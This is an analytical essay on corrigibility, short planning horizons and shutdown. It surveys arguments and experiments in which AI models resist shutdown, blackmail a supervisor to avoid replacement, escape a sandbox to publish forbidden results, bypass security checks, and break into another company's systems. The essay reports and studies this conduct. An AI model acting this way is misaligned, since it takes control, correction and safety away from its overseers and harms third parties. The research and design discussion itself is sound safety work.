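P3 differs from the others because it concerns what a system values. A system can plan better, model the world more completely, and gain more ways to act while still giving no weight to anything after the current step, so greater capability alone does not change whether P3 holds. Demand for longer tasks can change it, because developers can meet that demand by lengthening the step, rewarding results over longer periods, or running short-sighted parts in a loop. Developers therefore have more control over P3 than over P4, but to keep a system short-sighted they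 have to keep refusing profitable changes.

### MIRI's case that intelligence undermines corrigibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised under its earlier name, argues that the problem does not depend on any single premise. Its essay *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins by arguing that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them, so a smart enough AI system has a reason to resist correction. In the same way, someone who objects to murder would refuse a pill that would make them enjoy it, even though they would feel differently after taking it.

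The essay then claims that corrigibility is "anti-natural". Solving hard problems means finding strategies that nobody anticipated and getting round obstacles. A developer's safeguards are also obstacles when they make a goal harder to reach, and the kind of thinking that solves technical problems can also find ways past them. Developers can try to make exceptions for their own interventions, but MIRI expects these to be fragile. Training for corrigibility may also produce behaviour that resembles it only under training conditions. MIRI concludes that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably ruin at least one of the two.

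If this is right, a short planning horizon gives little protection. The argument depends on how powerfully a system searches for solutions, not on how far ahead it looks, and a system can get around an obstacle within one long step.

Thorstad's point that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, applies to the first part of the case. Ngo doubted the second part in 2021. Obedience seemed to him just as plausible a rough goal for a mind as making paperclips, and he thought that training on large amounts of data that rewarded obedience might make that goal about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had selected people for passing on their genes, yet people came to want things that only went along with it. He expected training for obedience to fail in the same way.

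Shah disagreed about the pace of change. He expected the shallow rules of thumb in AI systems to become less shallow gradually, while he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper break between a collection of such rules and genuine planning. If Shah is right, developers will see moderately capable systems resist correction in small ways before they build very capable ones, and can learn from this.

MIRI's argument is most convincing about ability. A robot that can find its way round a blocked corridor probably has most of the skill it needs to get round an operator standing in it. Whether it uses that skill depends on whether it treats the operator as another obstacle, and the similarity of the two problems does not show that it will. The essay's claim is also qualified by the word "usually" in its title, and it is about intelligence that works across many domains.

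### Prohibiting long-term planning agents

If competition pushes developers towards planning and longer horizons, individual restraint may not be enough. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as a system designed to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a goal better over a long period.

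They favour a prohibition over safety tests because they do not think tests can show whether a capable agent is safe. Such an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape control would itself be dangerous. They leave regulators to determine which capabilities are dangerous and what resources an agent would need to acquire them.

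The proposal treats P1 and P3 together as the danger and permits powerful systems that lack them. This is a sensible place to draw the line, since P3 is the premise developers can most easily choose not to restore. Enforcing the line would be harder. METR already has difficulty measuring tasks longer than 16 hours, and its tests do not show how far ahead a system's preferences reach. A regulator who examined the office program's language model would find a component that works for one day and is then discarded. The regulator would have to examine the loop, the notes and the question the program gives the model each morning to find the agent that plans for a month.

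## Shutdown behaviour in language models that carry out long tasks

A language model that runs in a loop can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Researchers can therefore tell one to stop partway through a task and record what it does.

### A maths test with a shutdown in the middle

The best-known experiment of this kind is a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would start a shutdown script. An obedient model would run the command anyway and leave the list unfinished. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

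The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. He finds the effect of clearer instructions more surprising. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else the model had been asked to do.

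BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, found that OpenAI's smaller o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, even though its standing instructions asked it to allow it. Schlatter and colleagues had measured 23.4% for the same model under the same conditions. They also found that the request worked less well in the standing instructions than in the user's message. This is awkward for developers, who would normally put such a rule in the standing instructions.

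### What clearer instructions changed

For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test at Google DeepMind and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. They used a stricter standard and counted a model as complying only if it fetched the next problem immediately. Submitting its answers early or looking through the files counted as a failure.

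Gemini met this standard in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the user's message told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs. In the remaining runs, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the maths, or at least to avoid losing its answers. Sometimes it did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The researchers then told it that shutdown took priority over all other instructions and that it should comply by fetching the next problem. Compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when they added that they would wipe Gemini and replace it with a newer model. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. BlueDot also found no resistance in 100 runs of o4-mini with instructions modelled on these.

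When the researchers kept the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time. This is good evidence against a strong desire to keep running for its own sake, at least in this test, but the models may still have protected themselves in the other versions in order to finish the maths. Gemini may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. It raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle in 33% of its failures to comply with the original instructions, and in 89% of the failures that remained after the advance warning.

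Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude from the Palisade study that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to a catastrophe:

- The test involved no significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, one model out of thirteen.
- Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the behaviour by clarifying the instructions further.

The lack of harm from continuing is a serious gap, since a model might well treat a request to stop differently if it knew that continuing was dangerous. The argument about Grok 4 is weaker, because o4-mini also resisted in nearly a quarter of runs after being told to comply. And Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model on which clear instructions had worked least well.

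In the discussion under their post, one of the authors distinguished between a model that avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task and a model that has learned a general tendency to preserve itself in training. The author saw evidence only of the first, and thought developers could largely control it by telling models which instructions take priority. A critic replied that this distinction is not very reassuring, because if staying on helps with almost any task, a model that works this out afresh in every session will behave much like one with a lasting desire to survive. The critic also expected this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

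The results of an Anthropic experiment are harder to attribute to an unfinished task. Claude 4 read fictional emails which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models Anthropic tested still blackmailed the supervisor when they had no explicit goal and the emails said their replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that this came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

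### Shutdown requests inside recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tries to make such tests less artificial by starting from recordings of ordinary work. The researchers cut a recording at a chosen point, insert a shutdown request and let the model under test respond as if the work so far were its own. The model can stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or ask the surrounding program to check that the request carries the operator's cryptographic signature. It can also issue more commands for the task, but the program doesn't carry them out. The researchers count delays, refusals and further commands as non-compliance.

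The recordings came from 50 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with AI assistants. Seven models were each tested with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table also shows the Terminal-Bench results when the researchers removed the signature check, and how many of 32 fake requests, hidden in files or data that the model read, made the model stop.

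| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
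| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Some of the non-compliance without a signature check may be sensible caution, because a model that obeys every message telling it to stop will also obey one that an attacker has hidden in a spreadsheet. Low non-compliance also doesn't guarantee that a model stops. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped in only 71.5% of tests. In another 20%, it didn't stop, but its reply didn't count as non-compliance.

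Doubts about who sent the request can't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the program had confirmed the signature. About a quarter of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat put the task first. Another 18.5% accepted the shutdown but used the delay command, which looks more like a misunderstanding than resistance. On SWE-bench, more than half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason for continuing. Kimi K3 received a warning that its budget had nearly run out, along with an instruction to stop, and treated the warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

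Non-compliance did not consistently rise or fall as the recording progressed. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% in the first tenth to 1.2% in the last, and no reply in the first 40% cited nearly finished work as the reason. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, as fewer of its replies called the request suspicious. On SWE-chat, the overall rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. Biyani and colleagues measured position by counting messages, which is only a rough guide to how much work was left.

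They also point out that their method tests only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The method does not test goals that a model acquired in training either, because the only goals in these tests come from the task.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that arose during ordinary use within the company of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of the closed environment in which it ran. In one case, a user had told it to share its results only inside the company, but the task came with instructions for participants to publish them. After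 an hour of trying, the model got past the restrictions and published the results, whereas earlier models had given up on publishing.

In another case, the model bypassed a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that examines a whole run and can pause it. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. OpenAI then restored limited access.

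Longer runs can restore P4, the ability to find a way of preventing shutdown, even if the model becomes no more skilful. The incidents OpenAI describes show how, although none of them involved resistance to shutdown. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that gives up after ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and one that makes 300 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time.

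*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a larger incident from July 2026. During a test of their hacking abilities, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their test. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The incident shows that an operator may not know there is anything to stop. Because Hugging Face stopped the attack, the incident doesn't show how the agents would have responded to an order from their operator.

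### Whether errors in long tasks pursue a goal

The model that spent an hour trying to publish its results was persistently working towards something its user had forbidden. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that errors in long tasks often lack this consistency. They had models attempt the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

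error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Incoherence here is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, if a model passes a software test, scored 0 or 1, in 60% of attempts, its average score of 0.6 is 0.4 below the target of 1. The squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so incoherence is 0.24 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 60%.

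Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. This also held between longer and shorter attempts by the same model at the same task, although both scored about equally well. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was less clear. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time.

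Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that advanced systems are more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than through the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this argument shifts between a technical and an ordinary meaning of "incoherence". The arithmetic supports the objection, because a model that fails every attempt for lack of skill has an incoherence of zero, the same as one that fails every attempt on purpose. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results could also be explained by something unrelated to the models tested. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

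The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective in their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, consistent errors would make up most of the errors as models improve. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks even when it is told to stop would be one such mismatch.

Inconsistent resistance would be easier to overcome. If a model ignored 11.7% of shutdown requests at random, it would ignore three in a row about 0.16% of the time. But repeating the request wouldn't help if the same thing made the model refuse every time, or if it had already disabled the switch.

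### What a shorter horizon would change

These experiments suggest three explanations for resistance to shutdown, and each gives a different answer to whether a shorter horizon would reduce it.

If a model plans to keep itself running, it resists shutdown because it predicts that it would lose something it values. A planning horizon too short to include the benefit of resisting would remove this incentive. If the model's only goal is to finish its task, the incentive should return near the end, when the reward for finishing falls within the horizon. The rise in non-compliance towards the end of the SWE-bench recordings would fit this explanation.

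The behaviour would also fit a trained habit of finishing tasks. Training rewards models for completed work, so it may strengthen any behaviour that keeps the work going, much as the coffee robot can learn to avoid interruption without looking ahead. Such a habit doesn't depend on what the model predicts when it acts, so telling the model to consider only its next step might make little difference. Developers would have to change the training, for instance by rewarding single steps instead of completed tasks.

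If a model resists shutdown because it has misread its instructions, how far ahead it plans shouldn't matter directly. "Finish the list" and "allow yourself to be shut down" can conflict even if only one problem is left. But shorter runs could still help, because the model would have less time to lose track of an instruction. So finding less resistance in shorter tasks would not by itself show that the models had been planning for their own survival.

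Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one model with rewards that cover different lengths of time, checking that the copies are equally capable, and giving them the same shutdown requests at the same points in the same tasks. None of the language-model studies described here does this. Schlatter and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways, Biyani and colleagues varied when the request arrived, and OpenAI's long-running model differed from its predecessors in ability as well as persistence. The closest experiment is Farquhar and colleagues' box-pushing test, in which a long training horizon led agents to block the camera and a one-step horizon did not.

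## What not planning leaves out, and planners designed to accept correction

A system could pass every shutdown test of this kind and still be far from corrigible. Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible system to avoid manipulating its programmers, to repair or report broken safety measures, and to keep itself and its successors correctable. A system that doesn't plan meets some of these requirements much more easily than others.

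### The requirements one at a time

Tolerating shutdown is easy for an agent that doesn't plan. A coffee robot without a planner leaves its off switch alone unless a rule or a reward has taught it to interfere with it, as happened with the robot that learned to brush the cover shut.

Avoiding manipulation is less certain. Suppose the robot also sends its supervisor a report each evening, choosing whichever stock phrase has the highest stored value. If it reports a rattling wheel, the supervisor keeps it in the workshop the next day and it delivers nothing, but if it reports "no problems", it makes ten deliveries. If training credits each report with the next day's deliveries, the robot will learn to send "no problems" whatever state its wheels are in. Soares and colleagues forbid attempts to deceive, and a robot that makes no predictions arguably isn't attempting anything, but the supervisor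 still ends up with a false belief. Crediting each report only with the supervisor's immediate rating removes the incentive to protect the next day's deliveries, but people may well rate good news highly. The lack of planning does help if the old phrases stop working, because the robot can't think up a better lie and has to find one by trial and error while people are watching.

A device can report a fault in a safety measure without planning if an engineer foresaw the fault. A smoke alarm, for example, chirps when its battery runs low. But if a cleaner stacks boxes in front of the robot's switch, no rule about broken switches applies, because the switch and its cable are intact. To recognise the problem, the robot has to predict that a person in a hurry couldn't reach the switch. That prediction is enough for a warning, which a forecasting system such as the Scientist AI could give if somebody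 asked it the right question. Moving the boxes without blocking the fire door is harder, because the robot has to compare the results of putting them in different places. A network trained on many fault reports might still respond sensibly to the boxes, but developers couldn't count on this for the faults least like those in training.

Only a system that builds things has successors to keep correctable, but many AI systems now write programs. One that doesn't plan could learn to include a stop command in every program, but this doesn't ensure that the command will still work after a program copies itself to other machines. Somebody has to think through what the program will do, and if the system doesn't, its developers must. This is manageable for a coffee robot but much harder for a system whose work the developers can't follow.

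### Corrigibility as being a good tool

In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell propose an account of corrigibility in which a screwdriver is a central example. People usually solve problems with plans that contain gaps. For example, someone may decide to hang paintings before working out how to attach them to the wall. A tool is something that fills many similar gaps, and a good tool does so without disturbing the rest of the plan. A screwdriver that sprayed flames from its handle could still turn screws well, but nobody could safely use it in a wooden building.

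Most jobs also go better if people can see what is happening and adjust it; a good drill, for example, lets its user feel when the resistance suddenly rises. Wentworth and Lorell do not count this as part of what makes something a tool, but they think nearly every job requires it in practice.

On this account, the danger in a planner comes from what it plans about. Wentworth and Lorell think a system can optimise very hard within its task and still be a tool, and they don't think corrigibility implies limited reasoning. To them, myopia does seem a core part of being a tool, in the sense that a tool has no long-range goal beyond the job its user gave it. Their example is buying yoghurt, a job with unspoken conditions such as not spending all your savings. For the coffee robot, one such condition would be to leave the off switch as it was.

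This arrangement leaves the long-term planning to the user, who has to decide what they want and divide the work into tasks. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that nobody could simply ask a powerful corrigible AI to "solve alignment", because a person confused about a problem can't yet say which parts to hand over.

Non-planning systems look better under this account than under the requirement-by-requirement test, since a screwdriver can't meet the requirement to report a blocked off switch. But a general-purpose tool has to avoid side effects in places its designers never saw, and to do that it probably has to predict them. One reader of the essay proposed that a corrigible AI should affect the world only in ways its operators have approved, and should list the predictable effects of each plan so that they can veto it. Such a system would need more foresight than an ordinary planner. Wentworth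 and Lorell also leave open what counts as a side effect, which is the part of the account a developer would most need to specify.

### Changing what the planner wants

Thornley writes that an agent needs both the means and the motive to resist shutdown, so developers can try to remove either one. Removing the means is difficult and makes the agent less useful, because its usefulness depends on web browsing, robot limbs and an understanding of the wider world. He therefore proposes changing the motive. On this view, planning is harmless in itself, and the problem is the planner's preferences.

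In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes develops the diagnosis by distinguishing preferences about future states of the world from all other preferences. He borrows a story about a diner who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, another cent to swap it back, and so on. The diner is wasting his money if he cares about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he is paying for the enjoyment of making the waiter run back and forth.

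Byrnes suspects that preferences about future states alone can't produce corrigibility, because people want to be able to switch an AI off at any time, not just at the end. He sketches a planner that scores each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the scores. The word "remain" matters because an AI could ensure that people end up in control by seizing power now and handing it back later.

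For the coffee robot, locking the cover is worth 9 points and walking past is worth 5. If the robot also subtracts 6 points from any plan that takes control away from people, locking is worth only 3, so it walks past. The robot still satisfies all four premises, but something else it values now outweighs the benefit of staying on. A plan to build a successor that people can't correct would also score badly, while a plan to clear the boxes away from the switch could score well.

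The design depends on the AI learning what "in control" means and applying it sensibly in situations where the meaning becomes unclear. Byrnes calls this an important, hard and open problem, and suggests that the AI could give a lower score to plans involving such situations or ask a person. A commenter objected that the proposal was too abstract to evaluate, and that Byrnes should define "the humans remain in control" mathematically for a simple toy environment. Another pointed out that earlier work on corrigibility had used preferences over whole histories. Byrnes accepted the correction, but thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had still not considered an AI that cares only partly about the long term and is only slightly less powerful as a result. That reply does not provide the requested mathematics, which matters because a weighted score protects people only up to a point. For example,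 a penalty of 6 would not stop the robot from locking the cover if doing so gained it 50 points.

Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to act on preferences about the distant future, and he criticises people who think developers could build a general AI that never does. The planner he proposes would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about making them, but he notes that people have invented rocket engines while caring about many things besides future states.

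### Agents that do not care how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training a planning agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until shutdown. Such an agent would rather deliver ten coffees than nine in an eight-hour run, but it has no preference between either of these and any one-hour run. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will pursue its goals while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

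Suppose the robot runs for one hour if somebody presses the switch and for eight hours if nobody does. Locking the cover reduces the chance of a press from 50% to 5%, but it takes time.

| | Coffees in a one-hour run | Coffees in an eight-hour run | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cover alone | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Lock the cover | 0 | 9 | 8.55 |

An ordinary planner compares the averages and locks the cover. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length, and it leaves the cover alone because that is better at both lengths. It still works toward coffees eight hours away, unlike an agent with a very short horizon.

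The protection disappears when interfering with the switch has no disadvantage for the agent, or has benefits that outweigh the disadvantages. If driving over the switch's cable saves time in runs of both lengths, Thornley's agent will drive over it, just as the one-step agent did. It also has no reason to spend time mending a broken switch, because mending affects only how long the run is likely to last.

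To train such agents, Thornley and his colleagues reduce the reward for a run if the agent has already chosen a run of that length in the same series. The agent does best by choosing lengths at random and collecting as much reward as it can in each run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) reports successful tests on small gridworlds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the method on deep reinforcement-learning agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured an agent's usefulness as the share it collects of the maximum reward possible in a run of that length. Their reinforcement-learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on this measure than conventionally trained ones, depending on the algorithm.

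*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports a test that was unfamiliar to the language models, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 before training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's average fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. After training, it was the most likely choice on 1% or less. This is encouraging for an unfamiliar test, but 0.30 is still high. A model that influenced its shutdown with that probability at each of ten independent opportunities would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once.

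Thorstad argues that the method sacrifices too much performance. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both available coins, while a neutral agent does so only about half the time. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. He likens this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you kept the money. This is a bad argument because not paying makes you more likely to go to jail.

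The loss grows with what a longer run could achieve. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins and the ordinary agent gets 100. With two equally likely lengths, the neutral agent can lose at most half of what it could have collected, but with ten it can lose up to nine-tenths. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from the number of coins collected. A defender could also reply that the agent should not prolong its own run. That reply is good if people decide how long the agent runs, but weaker if staying on is part of the job, as it is for a robot that has to plug itself in every night, assuming that a flat battery counts as shutdown.

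### Ranked objectives and what the theorem covers

Byrnes's weighted score leaves open how large the weight on human control has to be. Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), answers this for a simple game in which an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. He first proves that maximising a single stream of reward can't satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for the shutdown problem in every environment of a certain kind. These environments let the agent tamper with its own rewards, and their reward functions mistakenly assign positive scores to disasters. He then gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

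- **Deference:** wait for approval.
- **Switch access:** leave the off switch as likely to work as it would be if the agent did nothing.
- **Truthfulness:** send only true messages.
- **Caution:** avoid changing what it would be possible to achieve afterwards.
- **Task:** do the job.

The agent adds up the five scores, but the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety objectives. Suppose the weights are 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 16 points. Truthfulness, caution and the task can together raise it by at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points, so the agent waits. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, every optimal policy in the one-round game waits, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth, acts cautiously and only then pursues the task.

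He also shows that a corrigible agent need not be beneficial. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes a vigilant person who stops the agent whenever its proposed action looks worse than shutting down. The agent needs approval at every step, which brings back the delays Gwern expected developers to want to remove.

A further theorem covers runs of many steps and agents that create other agents, which must inherit the same five objectives. It limits the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its objectives or plans its actions slightly wrongly. But it requires each of three safety margins between the weights to exceed

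2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ / (1 − γ)

where α₁ to α₅ are the weights, B is the largest possible task score and γ is the discount factor. The margin for caution is always smaller than α₄, and the four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄. So γ / (1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, which means that the discount factor must be less than 1/9. An agent this impatient gives a reward two steps away about 1% of its full weight. More patient agents might behave just as well, but the theorem doesn't show that they would. Nayebi's guarantee for planners therefore applies only to planners that are already close to myopic.

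The strongest objection is that the proofs assume the system has learned its objectives accurately, which is the hardest part. If the learned total score is never wrong by more than 0.01, the chance of failure in one round is at most about 7% in the most favourable case, given the weights above and a perfect planner. This error limit must hold even in situations unlike anything in training, and no set of tests can establish that it does. Nayebi replied in 2025 that learning the objectives accurately is an ordinary machine-learning problem. In the 2026 version, he adds that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models.

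His agent also offers little active assistance. The switch-access objective penalises any difference from doing nothing, so it discourages the agent from repairing a broken switch as well as from breaking a working one. An agent that stays silent gets the maximum score on the truthfulness objective, so that objective gives it no reason to report a broken switch.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

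*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. The AI would aim to empower its principal, the person or group in charge of it, without manipulating them, and would do other tasks because the principal asks it to. Harms opposes adding other basic goals, such as ethical ones, because the AI might then protect its own flawed version of ethics from correction.

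This design most directly requires active assistance. The robot would report the boxes in front of its switch because a blocked switch reduces the principal's power, and it would have the same reason to make its successors correctable. But it would also serve a principal with terrible aims, and Harms thinks this risk of misuse is probably the proposal's greatest flaw.

He shares Christiano's hope that developers need only make an AI almost corrigible, because it would then help them make it more corrigible. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this by comparing the AI to a cargo ship whose builder can test it only on a lake. The builder can fix the leaks and poor handling found there until the ship passes every test. But the lake can't reproduce the conditions that determine whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust, so the builder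 also needs a theory of waves and corrosion. An AI might face similarly untested conditions after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims.

Suppose a system starts with 100 flaws, of which 95 are visible in testing, and each round of repairs removes half of the remaining visible flaws. After ten rounds, the visible flaws are almost certainly gone, but the five hidden ones remain. A cooperative AI can help find the hidden flaws, but the essay argues that, like its developers, it would mostly be guessing about its future behaviour. Developers may also train away the signs of a problem without removing its cause. And an AI that helps design its successor may benefit from letting people make certain mistakes. Harms hopes to prevent this by making the AI averse to manipulation.

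In the comments on the essay, a reader suggested that an AI might begin to notice a problem while still being willing to report it. The essay's author agreed that this could happen when the change is gradual, as when the AI slowly realises how much more it knows than its overseer, but expected most changes to be faster. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages. The author thought this a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor trying to catch the doubts in time. The disagreement is largely about how quickly an AI's aims would diverge in new conditions, and neither side offers measurements. The objection is strong against the idea that getting close to corrigibility is enough, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is the wrong goal. Harms considers MIRI's claim that corrigibility is anti-natural perhaps the best argument against his approach.

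### Which route asks less of developers

The essay on the basin of attraction describes a kind of failure that a non-planning system avoids, in which an intelligent agent examines the habits behind its good behaviour and discards them because they get in the way of its goals. A system that never examines its habits can't reject them for this reason, although it may apply them where they do harm.

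The planners described here can do a wider range of work than a system that doesn't plan, but each design gives something up. Byrnes's planner accepts fewer paperclips, Thornley's passes up the benefits of running longer, and Nayebi's waits for approval. Harms's AI depends on its principal to choose worthwhile tasks. A system that doesn't plan gives up nothing on routine work, but it may be unable to do jobs that require new strategies.

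Developers who rely on a system not planning have to check both how the whole system chooses its actions and what its training rewarded. For a corrigible planner, they must establish that it has the right preference and that this preference holds in situations they haven't tested. Behavioural tests are harder to trust for a planner because it may recognise them, and Biyani and colleagues examine how recognisable their shutdown tests are. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate corrigibility. Developers can efficiently check a limited number of steps, however, so a short run is easier to certify regardless of the agent's preferences.

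A system that doesn't plan usually fails by repeating a bad habit, which people can notice and train away, whereas a planner with the wrong preference can look for a way past each new safeguard. But if developers later add planning to a system that lacked it, the system won't prefer to stay correctable unless someone has given it that preference.

This difference is a reason to combine the two approaches. In the break-even example, a preference for human control worth 2 points would restrain the agent with a discount factor of 0.7, but not the one with a discount factor of 0.99, which would give up to 49.5 points to disable its switch. So a weaker preference is enough when the horizon is short. The preference can also still work when a loop defeats the short horizon. In the office move, a one-day copy of the model that wants people to remain in control has a reason not to propose transferring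 the program to another machine.

The combination works less well for active assistance. Moving the boxes takes time now and helps only if somebody needs the switch later, so a very short-sighted robot won't move them to preserve human control. An overseer could reward the robot for moving them, as in MONA. Developers could also keep the robot short-sighted and use a separate system that can't act to predict each morning whether a person could still reach the switch and stop the robot.
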